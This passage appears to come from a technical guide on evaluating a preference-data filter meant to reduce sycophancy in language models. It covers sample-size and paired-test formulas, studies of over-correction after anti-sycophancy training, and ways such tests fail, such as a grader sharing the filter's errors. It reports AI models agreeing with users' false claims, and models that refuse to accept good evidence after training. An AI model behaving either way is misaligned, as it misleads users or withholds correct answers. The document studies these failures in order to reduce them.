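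The unflagged conversations show how far the filter's effect spreads. If inappropriate agreement falls there too, the filter has probably weakened a general preference for agreement. If pushback rises there but inappropriate agreement doesn't fall, the filter has made the model worse for calm users and may not have helped the people it was meant to protect.

People should sort the test conversations into groups without seeing the filter's decisions. If the filter sorts them, the conversations it misses will end up in the unflagged group, and the filter will appear to work better than it does.

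### The number of test prompts

A realistic effect to plan for is the final gap in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, 39.88% inappropriate agreement against 36.93%. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. If each model gets different prompts, the number needed for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

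The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.3988 and p₂ = 0.3693, n is about 4,260.

Giving both models the same prompts lowers this number. Some false claims fool nearly every model and others fool almost none, so when two models get different prompts, one of them may do better just because its prompts were easier. Comparing their answers prompt by prompt removes that source of noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for this paired test:

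n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ².

Here δ is the difference to detect and K is the number of times each model answers each prompt. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's answers vary on the same prompt. The term ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from prompt to prompt.

A developer can estimate these quantities from a small trial or start with a rule of thumb. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually about the same as the variance of one model's score. An unpaired comparison adds the variances of both models, so pairing roughly halves the number of prompts needed, to about 2,130.

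Sampling several answers per prompt can further reduce the number of prompts needed. Wang found that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. If that randomness accounts for two-thirds of the variance, four answers per prompt would reduce the number of prompts to about 1,070. Each model would then generate 4,260 answers instead of 2,130, so this approach means less work writing and labelling prompts but more computing.

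Other features of the test push the number up:

- Halving the difference to detect quadruples the number of prompts. A difference of 1.5 points would need about 8,200 paired prompts.
- These totals apply to each group that gets its own result. A developer who wants to detect a three-point change among distressed users needs about 2,000 prompts from distressed users who are wrong, and a separate set of valid claims for measuring pushback.
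- Related prompts count for less. Six rewordings of the kidney bean message aren't six independent tests. Miller found that allowing for related questions could triple the standard error, which would mean nine times as many prompts for the same precision.

More prompts don't reduce the differences between training runs, so they can't replace repeated runs.

Kaplan recommends two checks on the test itself, and both would suit a test of a filter. The first is to compare two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. A developer could also compare two models trained on the same full data with different random seeds. The second check is to create a known effect and see whether the test detects it. For example, the developer could mark the agreeing answer as preferred in an extra 5% or 10% of the comparisons that involve false claims, then retrain. If the test can't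 detect that change, it would probably also miss the benefit of a modest filter.

### Over-correction in models trained against agreement

Training against agreement bias can make a model less likely to correct a wrong answer when given evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured this in four open models. When a model answered a question correctly, a simulated user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered wrongly, it received a reference note with evidence for the right answer. A good model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

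They then trained the models with DPO on different sets of preference pairs. One set rewarded keeping a correct answer under pressure. Another combined those pairs with ones that rewarded changing a wrong answer in response to evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, on four sets of questions.

| Questions | Resist pressure only: giving in | Resist pressure only: accepting evidence | Both goals: giving in | Both goals: accepting evidence |
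|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (little-known facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (fact checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training the model to resist pressure made it give in less often on every set. On the fact-checking questions, it also made the model less likely to accept good evidence. The acceptance rate fell by 53.7 points, or by 48.9 points when the user presented the same evidence as their own claim. Measuring only how often the model gave in would have made the training look successful.

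Training for both goals removed most of the damage, but the model then gave in more often than before on the mathematics questions. Training a model to resist pressure can also make it worse if it already does well. Qwen3-8B gave in only 17% of the time before this training, and afterward it gave in more often on all four sets.

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, looked for the same problem in older models. They took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and added a user's tentative suggestion of the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples that discourage sycophancy accepted the suggestion 27% to 47% of the time, while models that were only told to think step by step accepted it 61% to 75% of the time. There is no figure for the models before fine-tuning, so the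 size of the drop it caused is unknown.

Over-correction doesn't seem inevitable. Beigi and colleagues' own method rewards each reasoning step for making the correct answer more certain. It reduced sycophancy more than the fine-tuning did, and the models still accepted 65% to 80% of correct suggestions.

Models that have had no special treatment show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested how often models change an answer to match a suggestion. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rate rose to only 27% for Opus 5 and to 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct, so some of Opus 5's apparent resistance to sycophancy was a general reluctance to change its answers.

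Over-correction from a context filter would probably be milder than in Ma and colleagues' experiments, because the filter only deletes ratings and doesn't reward disagreement. The rebalanced version is riskier because it gives extra influence to answers that challenge the user. In both cases, the developer should test whether the model still accepts a correction backed by good evidence.

### Signs of failure and their likely causes

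The most likely disappointing result is that the filtered model does no better than the one trained on randomly reduced data. The test may have been too small to detect an improvement. With 2,130 paired prompts, the 95% margin of error is about two points, so a measured difference of zero is consistent with a real improvement of nearly two points. The known-effect check helps to show whether the test was too small.

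If the test was sensitive enough, the bias may have come from SFT, as most of it did in the models Yang and colleagues tested. But if the SFT model agrees with false claims much less often than the full-data model, preference training added a bias that the filter didn't remove. The detector may have missed too many conversations, or the bias may come from calm users or from ordinary ratings that reward agreeing with users who are right. Auditing the ratings left after filtering can help distinguish these causes.

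Colder or more contrary answers suggest that the filter deleted ratings the model needed, such as those that marked down unjustified pushback. If pushback rises only in the filtered model, the filter is probably the cause. If it also rises in the model trained on randomly reduced data, the cause is more likely to be the loss of data. The developer could give the flagged ratings a lower weight instead of deleting them, or restore those that involve valid claims.

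Worse replies to distressed users are a more serious failure, and the agreement measures may not reveal them. A reply can correctly refuse to endorse the woman's plan to cut off her sister and still lecture her, or overlook a sign that she is in danger. Clinicians or other people with relevant experience should compare the replies without knowing which model wrote them. If the replies have become worse, the reward model has probably lost its examples of what upset people found helpful and now scores replies to them by what calm people liked. In that case, independent raters could supply new ratings of the deleted conversations.

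A filter can also appear to work because the grader makes the same mistakes. Suppose one language model both filters the data and grades the test, and it misses the distress in "My husband moved out on Tuesday. Should I have seen it coming?" Ratings from such conversations stay in the training data, and the test counts similar messages as calm. The results for distressed users then leave out people like those the filter missed.

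The rebalanced version has a similar weakness. If the model that labels claims wrongly labels as true the claim that the Great Wall is visible from space, it will treat ratings that reward this claim as valid. If the same model grades the test, it will also count the trained assistant's agreement with the claim as justified.

Kaplan argues that a judge's constant biases mostly cancel out when it scores two versions of a model, unless the versions differ only in ways the judge can't detect. That exception is much more likely when the filter and the grader make the same errors. The developer should use a grader from a different model family, with validity labels that people have checked in advance, and have people grade a random sample of answers from all four models. If the filtered model's advantage is much smaller in the human grades, the grader probably shares the filter's errors.
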